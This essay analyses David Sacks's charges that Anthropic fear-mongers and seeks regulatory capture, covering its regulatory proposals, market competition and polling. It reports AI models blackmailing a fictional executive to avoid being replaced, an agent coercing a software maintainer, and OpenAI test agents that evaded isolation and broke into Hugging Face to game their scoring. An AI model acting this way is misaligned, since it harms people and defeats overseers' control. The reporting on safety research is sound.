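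Some startups are both customers and competitors of Anthropic. Cursor built its product largely on Anthropic's models. In February 2025, eight months before the statement, Anthropic launched a competing coding tool, Claude Code. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot came to hold roughly equal shares of the market, together more than 70%.

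The overlap has grown since then. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* cited a count of 13 industry-specific Anthropic tools, including products for law, finance and small businesses. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 and quietly reduced its performance for customers who were building their own AI software or hardware. After complaints, it agreed to tell them when they were getting a weaker model, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. That April, Martin Casado of Andreessen's venture capital firm had predicted that the model makers would soon keep their most powerful systems to themselves. He too had an interest in the matter, as an investor and board member at Cursor.

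Anthropic's defenders can point out that its customers have survived the competition. "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor," a company representative said in remarks that Semafor quoted. Competing with a customer is also very different from using the law against it. These cases only weaken the argument that, because startups buy its product, Anthropic would never gain by harming them. The revenue threshold in SB 53 is better evidence for Amodei, because it spares small rivals as well as small customers.

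### China and chips

The week he published his post, Sacks told an audience in San Francisco that China was the only other country with the talent and technology to "basically beat us in AI". He had long argued that a patchwork of state laws could make America lose the AI race.

Amodei wrote that a single state law covering only the largest companies is a much smaller danger than filling Chinese data centres with American chips that China cannot make for itself. Critics of the patchwork of state laws were worried about their combined effect, but his comparison covered only one. He gave no estimate of the harm on either side. He added that Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales of its services to firms under Chinese control, and that it gave up significant revenue by doing so. Outsiders can check the policy, but he gave no figure for the revenue.

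Amodei also disagreed with the administration on chip exports. Nolan noted that Amodei had recently criticised its handling of export restrictions. In the statement, he presented this view as agreement with two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, and did not mention the White House. At least one outlet, The Decoder, missed the disagreement. Its article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* described his hard line on China as "closely following Trump's policy".

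### Political bias

Amodei cited research only on political bias. A January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most other major providers' models. This source was well chosen, since Anthropic's critics could hardly dismiss it as left-wing. In a Stanford study that May, users rated many rival models as more biased than Anthropic's. For Anthropic's newest models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Amodei relied on the company's own tests.

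Amodei made the modest claim that Claude was not "uniquely" biased, and he conceded that no model is balanced in every reply. Nextgov reported him as saying that Claude's outputs had no detectable bias, but his statement did not say that. He addressed only bias in the product, not Sacks's separate complaint about diversity requirements in state laws.

Amodei wrote that any model sometimes gives a politically slanted answer because models learn in ways "not yet well-understood" and developers "are never fully in control of their outputs". Eight days earlier, Clark had given much the same facts as reasons to be afraid.

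### What Amodei left out

Amodei did not name Sacks, mention Clark's essay or use the words "regulatory capture". Omitting Sacks's name kept the tone civil without weakening the argument. But the argument was weaker for not addressing the charge of regulatory capture, which would have required him to explain whether the rules Anthropic supports give it an advantage over its competitors. He gave some relevant facts, such as the revenue threshold and SB 53's coverage of Anthropic itself, but never raised the question.

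Amodei said even less about the accusation of fear-mongering. He promised to speak "honestly about risks and benefits" and closed by writing that the stakes were too great for anything else. But he did not explain why Anthropic's founders are worried about AI. He described no catastrophe, gave no evidence that one was possible, and did not repeat or withdraw his warning about white-collar jobs. The only risk he discussed at any length was that America might lose its lead to China.

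A year later, Anthropic was blunter with investors, warning in its filing to sell shares that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list even remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a disaster is. Still, Amodei's reply did not mention such dangers, even though Sacks had accused the company of exaggerating them.

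### Reassurance or common ground?

Amodei responded to an attack mainly by listing points of agreement. One possible reading is that he was reassuring customers and investors. As Axios pointed out, an AI company that falls out with the administration can lose government contracts and influence over policy. His second paragraph fits this reading. In it he called Anthropic the fastest-growing software company in history and reported that its annualized revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. Nobody had disputed this growth, and it had no bearing on Anthropic's policy positions, but it would matter to an anxious investor. 404 Media thought he had written the whole statement to calm anxious investors.

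The other reading is that he meant what he wrote. Nextgov noted that in September, before Sacks's post, he had spoken in favour of the administration's light approach to regulation. Anthropic had also praised the Action Plan before the post. He gave up nothing of substance, and still opposed the moratorium, defended SB 53 and wanted tighter controls on chips. If he had cared only about placating the White House, he would probably have softened at least one of those positions. Axios called the statement damage control but also found it consistent with the views Anthropic had held all along.

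Both readings can be right, since a person can sincerely hold many opinions and choose to publicize only those his audience shares. The best sign that Amodei chose carefully is that he left out AI's dangers. Quoting Vance also let him treat the quarrel as a disagreement with one adviser rather than with the government, which Nolan picked up on when she wrote that he had turned the vice president's words against Sacks. That framing depended on Sacks being alone in his suspicions, but Vance had already voiced the same ones in Paris.

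## Has Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of AI?

Accusing a company of fear-mongering can mean that it doesn't believe its own warnings, that the warnings are wrong, or that it times and words them to suit itself. Each complaint needs different evidence. Amodei did not address the subject in his October 2025 statement, but in January 2026 he published an essay on AI's imminent risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

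### Do Anthropic's founders believe their warnings?

Three days after Sacks's post, Albergotti wrote that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He was relying on his many years of experience of corporate spin as a reporter. Clark and Amodei's record is firmer evidence, because both gave similar warnings before Anthropic existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper with Amodei as lead author, described how machine-learning systems could cause accidents by pursuing badly specified goals. Later that year he and Clark described their boat-race experiment while working at OpenAI, which was then a non-profit with nothing to sell.

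Amodei and Clark had also been too cautious at least once. In February 2019, when Amodei was a research director at OpenAI and Clark ran policy, the company held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Albergotti quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but calls Anthropic's mission hypocritical because the company benefits from framing safety as a problem. Shapira accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing," meaning that by building AI itself, the company makes the danger look manageable and gives everyone else an excuse to build AI too. He thinks Anthropic makes AI look too safe, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

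A company can sincerely believe warnings that also serve its interests. But if Anthropic's warnings are a sales tactic, its rivals have used it too. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech conspiracy?* notes that the leaders of the most capable AI companies have all said publicly that their technology might end the world.

### The blackmail test

In April 2026, shortly after he stepped down as AI czar, Sacks accused Anthropic of repeatedly using fear to market its products. He cited an experiment in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive.

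Anthropic first reported the result in May 2025, in the safety report for its new model Claude Opus 4. The result made headlines, including *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025). A month later Anthropic published a larger study covering 16 models from several developers, which Fortune (2025) also reported.

In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, researchers told each model that it was "Alex", an agent that monitors email for an invented company and can send messages without anyone's approval. They gave it the goal of serving American interests. The model could learn from the emails that the company was turning to a more global strategy, that an executive named Kyle Johnson would replace it later that day with a system that shared the new strategy, and that Johnson was having an affair. The researchers did not tell the model to blackmail him. They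 ran each model 100 times and counted how often it used the affair to stop the replacement. In a second version, they gave the model no goal and described its replacement as a better performer with the same priorities.

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate with conflicting goals and replacement | Blackmail rate with replacement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | 73% |
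| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | about 0% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. In the first version, explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

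The researchers produced these numbers by repeatedly rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave and by ruling out honest alternatives. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the chief executive and the rest of the board could not be reached. The researchers conceded that placing the affair and the shutdown side by side might have nudged the models into using the affair to stop the shutdown.

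The researchers also checked whether the model was blackmailing only because it thought it was being tested. In 500 further trials, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It stated that it was in about 65% of the trials, and it blackmailed in only 6.5% of those. In about a fifth of the trials it stated that the situation was real, and it blackmailed in 55% of those. This suggests that the model wasn't simply doing what it thought testers wanted, although a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives its behaviour.

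Anthropic's conclusions were more modest than the headlines. It knew of no such case in real use, did not expect these scenarios to be common, and wrote that models preferred ethical means when these were available. It advised caution about giving models sensitive information with little supervision. It also argued that the findings showed why developers should publish how they test for such risks, which is close to what it was asking legislators to require.

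Some of the best evidence for Sacks comes from inside Anthropic. A member of its alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Amodei used the result this way almost immediately, opening his June 2025 article against the moratorium with the story of an AI that threatens to expose its user's affair.

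So Anthropic ran the test partly to persuade policymakers, which fits Sacks's older charge about regulation better than his newer one about marketing. A company that only wanted to sell Claude Opus 4 would be unlikely to announce that the model had tied for the highest blackmail rate. Sacks could answer that candour about safety helps Anthropic sell to businesses. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, observes that business customers and investors take Anthropic's talk of catastrophe as a sign of diligence.

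Anthropic's advertising is a clearer example of using fear in marketing. Gioino describes a television commercial that opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition scanning a crowd, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had thought it was satire.

Whether the blackmail test was good science is a separate question. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such experiments because they show that a model can produce a behaviour and which framings bring it out, even if they are weak evidence of how often it would happen. The post suggests measuring how long people need to coax the behaviour out of a model, which would give readers some idea of the odds. Anthropic published its code and caveats, but a figure like 96% reaches far more people than the caveats do.

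A year later, Anthropic researchers offered an explanation for the result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, which left it unprepared to act as an agent with tools. The researchers think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs tend to behave in fiction. This explanation supports anyone who suspected play-acting, but it also supports Anthropic's side, because a business wouldn't want an agent with access to its email to act out such a story, and the test had exposed a fault that Anthropic could repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed in the same test, though it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training.

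By then something similar had happened outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) cites an autonomous agent that submitted code to a widely used software library. When the maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into accepting it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic made a claim that outsiders could check more directly. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software weaknesses and considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, to secure their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing, which offered up to $100 million of free use.

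Sceptics saw a publicity stunt. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one early reaction that Mythos "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate it. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, collected more specific objections. A much-publicised attack on the Firefox browser had worked only with common security features switched off. The AI company Hugging Face also gave the weaknesses that Anthropic had highlighted to small, cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the models reproduced much of the same analysis. But recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a large program, so this second result undermines Anthropic's claims less than it seems to.

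In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, but with the boy also selling shares in "Wolf Inc." He then pointed out that the wolf does come in the fable.

The British government's AI Security Institute was able to test the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from its predecessors and reported significant improvement on simulated multi-stage attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could break into well-defended systems, a limit that Quinn stressed in his account of the tests.

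The most thorough review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It treats exploiting a known weakness and finding an unknown one as different skills, since an attacker needs both.

Anthropic was right about exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of three to 13 months, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend. Some earlier comparisons showed the two models as equal because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

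The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a code library that people and AI tools had already checked heavily, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that its main advantages in this work were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

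Anthropic had therefore claimed more than the public evidence could support, but the danger was real. Epoch AI expected that if such a model became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. Holding the model back gave them time to do that. It also gave Anthropic a well-known product that few could buy, and the public evidence cannot show how much that influenced the decision.

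### The Hugging Face break-in

Evidence from a competitor is useful here because Anthropic did not help produce it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work but no payment, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the findings.

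OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. A flaw in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, and these agents began looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

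OpenAI wanted agents that could solve security problems, but it measured success with an automatic score, and the agents pursued the score. The same thing happened in the boat race, with far less capable software. Clark's essay had warned of this gap between the goal and the measure, and OpenAI had nothing to gain from confirming his warning.

This incident alone is limited evidence. The agents were already working on hacking problems, so they had skills and instructions that most AI products lack. There was also too much material for people to read, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that it said were often unreliable. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their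 test environments to cheat.

Sacks's "goldilocks" picture of steady and manageable progress looked more plausible in October 2025, when much of the evidence of AI misbehaviour came from staged tests, than a year later. The later incidents support Anthropic's warning that developers can lose control of what their agents do, but a few months of incidents could hardly settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

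### Did the warnings turn the public against AI?

By the summer of 2026, critics were also blaming Amodei's warnings for making Americans hostile to AI. In a long post on X that August, he agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause, according to Fortune (2026). "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote, in a passage that Willison reproduced. He said people suspected that companies and governments were always "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that the causes of this distrust went back decades. He thought curing cancer would win people back, but advertisements promising a cure would not.

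The Pew Research Center has the longest run of data. It has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, from its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
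| Aged 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |

Nearly all the rise among adults as a whole came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared in that interval, and few Americans had heard of Anthropic. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that even in February 2026 only 6% said they used Claude, against 44% for ChatGPT. Such a little-known company probably did not move opinion so far by itself. But the industry as a whole may have contributed. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

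The critics have a better case for the past year, especially on jobs. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Among all adults, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, which only returned it to about its 2023 level. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a similar rise in the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, from 44% to 55% over the eleven months to March 2026.

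Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reported that alarming predictions about jobs were "clearly influencing" young adults' mood and that actual job losses were much rarer than people believed. It did not test whether the predictions had that influence. Young people were also looking for work when employers had become less willing to train beginners, and their pessimism may have come from that experience. Job loss was already among the main reasons for concern about AI when Pew first asked in 2021.

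*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei has since softened his forecast and now describes AI as multiplying what workers produce. Altman also softened his tone while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. This suggests that the need to win over investors may make AI executives more reassuring, which is the opposite of the commercial influence Sacks alleged.

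Amodei's own explanation also has a gap, because distrust that goes back decades cannot by itself account for a 14-point jump in one year. Gottfried and colleagues did find that about six in ten Americans lack confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly, and that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. But Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had been improving for two years before it slipped from 31% to 27% in 2026. Old suspicions may explain why people were ready to think badly of AI, but the arrival of chatbots and the fear for jobs better explain the timing. None of these surveys included a question about what had changed people's minds.

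Gioino thinks Amodei should talk about safety less, whatever first caused the distrust. Airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising, she writes, because it made passengers think of crashes. Pan Am advertised its security in the 1980s amid threats of hijackings and bombings, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie. But airlines still give every passenger a safety briefing, because the law requires one. Her comparison is a good argument against the commercial with the tombstones but a much weaker one against publishing the results of a blackmail test.

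## Is Anthropic's support for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture?

Sacks's main charge is that Anthropic wants regulation for its own advantage, which could be true even if the company's warnings are sincere. Economists have studied the same charge in other industries for half a century, and their work gives some idea of what evidence would support it.

### What economists mean by capture

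The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. He disputed the assumption that governments impose regulation on unwilling industries to protect the public. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He wrote that industries want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, limits on substitute products, and fixed prices. In American aviation, for example, the federal regulator had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938. Industries can get such rules because a few companies each have a lot at stake and watch closely, while millions of voters each lose a little and hardly notice.

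Stigler wrote mostly about whole industries. Sacks accuses a single firm of using rules against its competitors, which is closer to the subject of Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs more. The rivals then sell less or charge more, the market price rises, and the firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit. So Anthropic's support for a rule that costs it money is not necessarily against its own interest.

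Such rules often have sincere supporters too. Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, described the pattern in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that favor laws closing liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers profit because they have no legal competition that day. The two groups don't need to coordinate. Anthropic is an unusual case because its critics see it as both, making the moral argument for regulation and profiting from it.

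Nearly every rule benefits somebody, so on these theories almost any regulation can look like capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought people made the accusation too easily. They asked for an account of what the public interest requires, and evidence that the rule departs from it in the industry's favour and that the industry intended this and worked for it. They also described "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced instead of using them to keep newcomers out. Sacks did not accuse Anthropic of that, but it is relevant to the bill the company drafted in 2026.

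Congress has not enacted any of Anthropic's federal proposals, so the evidence can show at most an attempt at capture.

### What a compliance cost does to a small firm

A rule can favour a large firm even though the firm has to obey it. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $5 million a year on testing and paperwork, whatever its size. Suppose also that a large developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit and a small one keeps 8%.

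| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Cost of the law as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 10% |
| Profit with no exemption | $2.005 billion, after taking over the small firm's customers | A loss of $1 million, so it closes |
| Profit if firms below $500 million are exempt | $1.995 billion | $4 million |

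Without an exemption, the law costs the small firm more than its whole profit. If the large firm takes over all the small firm's customers and earns the usual 20% on their $50 million, it gains $10 million, twice what it spends on compliance. With an exemption, the large firm pays $5 million and gets nothing in return.

The exemption helps a growing company less, because it ends once revenue passes $500 million. The company must then pay the full $5 million a year to comply, or 1% of revenue, which it can probably afford. If compliance cost $50 million a year instead, it would take 10% of revenue, and the owners might prefer to stay below the threshold or sell to a larger rival. So an exemption protects competition less well as the rules above the threshold become more expensive.

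A rule looks more like regulatory capture if its cost falls mainly on firms smaller than the one proposing it, if established companies support it while newcomers oppose it, or if it requires companies to get permission before they can compete. The accusation is harder to sustain against a firm that accepts costly duties beyond what it already does.

### From disclosure to a power to block

Anthropic made four main sets of federal proposals between July 2025 and November 2026.

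| Proposal | Main duties | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency framework, July 2025 | Developers publish their safety procedures and test results | It could not |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* and the Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | Developers submit to outside testing for four kinds of risk, guard models against theft and report incidents | When outside testing points to an unacceptable risk |
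| Draft federal bill, published October 2026 | Registered evaluators check models and report imminent risks within 72 hours | When a federal court agrees that a catastrophe is foreseeable and imminent |
| Five measures, 30 November 2026 | Developers assess models used internally, host outside evaluators and wait before using a new model to build the next | When a model's abilities outrun its safeguards, even during training |

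Anthropic published the first of these, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, within a week of the Senate's vote on the moratorium. It would have applied only to the largest developers. Anthropic suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital. A start-up below those cut-offs would have had no obligations, and no company would have needed permission to release a model.

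The framework also cost Anthropic very little, because the company was already publishing this kind of information. In January 2026 Amodei said the aim of transparency legislation was to get "every frontier AI company" to follow such practices (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such a law raises competitors' costs more than Anthropic's, but those competitors were companies such as Google and OpenAI, which could easily afford to publish their test results. The largest technology companies had also lobbied for the moratorium that spring, which suggests they did not expect regulation to protect them.

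In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why he had begun with disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic could foresee serious dangers but not the form they would take, so a detailed law would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He warned that if a company fixes a rigid list of requirements in advance, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better-aimed laws later.

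Amodei thought it was time for those laws, mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview had shown about hacking. He proposed to treat frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before airlines can fly them. A qualified outsider would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model or have it withdrawn. Anthropic published a more detailed version, the Advanced AI Framework, at the same time. It combined duties on the most capable developers with public investment in society's defences, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

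This was much closer to what Stigler had described, because a newcomer could not sell a frontier model if the government objected. Amodei asked for safeguards against "political favoritism" and arbitrary decisions. He did not say how to keep the big developers from gaining influence over the testers, who would deal with almost no other companies. His comparison to aircraft is also awkward for him, because Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners. The high cost of designing an airliner probably explains most of that, but certification adds to the cost, and frontier AI is also expensive to develop.

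Other parts of the essay don't fit the accusation well. Amodei suggested that the government might fund long-term income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, either of which could cost Anthropic and its founders a great deal. He proposed this only if AI permanently destroys many jobs, so he risked little by suggesting it. He also warned that companies have sometimes grown strong enough to "capture the state", and gave the East India Company as an example.

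### The quarrel of August 2026

The argument that Amodei's October 2025 statement had avoided took place in public two months later. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on Sacks's podcast that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said that Anthropic might one day be the only private company left anywhere. Baker took this as proof of a "maximalist" vision in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use very powerful AI. Sacks called it "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture, arguing that strict rules only Anthropic could easily meet would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models.

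Anthropic's chief communications officer, Sasha de Marigny, called Baker's story "complete and utter nonsense". According to Fortune, Sacks later pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it. Baker was repeating what unnamed people had told him, and nobody has produced a recording or a witness. Even if Amodei did boast about how far his company might go, that would not show that he meant to get there through regulation.

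Amodei answered the accusation of regulatory capture in a long post on X. He wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see every regulation as slowing technology and leading to capture, while people "outside of this bubble" see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple because "it's complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

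Amodei conceded to critics that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power, but he said this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to survive. He added that open models solve only part of the problem, since their users still need computing power. He also wanted rules that left room for open models.

If Amodei's description of the proposals is accurate, they do the opposite of what Salop and Scheffman described, at least for firms below the thresholds. But start-ups that want to build their own frontier models would escape the rules only while they stayed small or kept to weaker models, and would face the full cost just as they became a threat to Anthropic. His argument is strongest for inexpensive duties such as disclosure, and weaker for an approval system, which can delay a newcomer's first important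 product.

Sacks replied that any agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI". He wrote that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. According to Sacks, Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize".

The DMV nickname exaggerates the number of applicants, since a DMV deals with every driver in a state and Amodei's agency would deal only with the few models above the computing threshold. Sacks's worry about delay is more reasonable. An agency short of expert staff could take months over even a few models, and the wait would hurt a start-up with one product more than a company already selling ten. His claim that only Anthropic could easily comply is implausible, because Google is far richer and OpenAI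 already employs safety staff.

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, accused Sacks of setting up a false choice. He repeated a joke from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a sandwich shop in San Francisco must obey more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he granted that this had become less true in California since SB 53. Kahn argued that food-safety rules probably keep some restaurants from opening, and that big chains comply more easily and have more lobbying power, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with inspections. He made the same point about the car industry, where he thought regulation was not the main cause of concentration. As for China, he noted that it already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear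 material.

Kahn shows that regulation and competition can coexist, which answers anyone who treats every safety rule as capture. But thousands of restaurants can survive inspections because each inspection costs little compared with their sales. Whether AI start-ups could survive testing depends on how much it costs, and Anthropic had not published an estimate.

### Would a slower race protect the leaders?

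Conservative critics also made a financial argument. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, a Washington Examiner column of 2 October, Lowe Doescher (2026) argued that unless Anthropic's revenue kept accelerating, the company could not afford for AI "to lose its effective oligopoly" (a market with only a few sellers).

Anthropic's stock market filing later that month strengthened this argument, because the company would owe its $417 billion in future lease payments even if cheaper rivals drove down the price of AI. Its annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, according to Bloomberg figures that Fortune cited, but the company needed that growth to continue. A rule that kept out cheap competitors would make those commitments less risky.

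This establishes a serious motive. But Anthropic's need for revenue also gives it a reason to dislike most safety rules, because they can delay sales of its new models. If Anthropic were acting on this motive, it would support rules only where they hold back its rivals more than itself.

Amodei's 12 September 2026 call for a slowdown was the proposal that came closest to this. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Amodei also wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that such coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

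A sceptical economist would read that sentence as describing a cartel. If the leading companies all agree to improve their products more slowly, each saves money on research and none loses its position in the market. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

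Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. He welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but did not trust the industry to police itself. In a later post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay selling shares. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks, while nothing in the voluntary scheme could punish Anthropic. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, took a similar line from the left in The New Republic. He thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

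The list of supporters also looked more like evidence of capture than it had in 2025. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the September call within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. When established companies that had opposed state regulation suddenly agree on slowing down, their competitors have reason to be suspicious. There is also an innocent explanation, since the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier had frightened people across the industry. Huang had an interest too, because a slowdown might leave Nvidia's chips unsold.

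The effect of a slowdown also counts against the accusation. Unlike an ordinary cartel or barrier to entry, a slowdown holds back the leading companies and gives their competitors time to catch up. It would protect Anthropic's lead only if the limits also stopped those competitors before they caught up.

### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Many people who had spent years asking for stricter AI laws were furious because they thought the bill was too weak.

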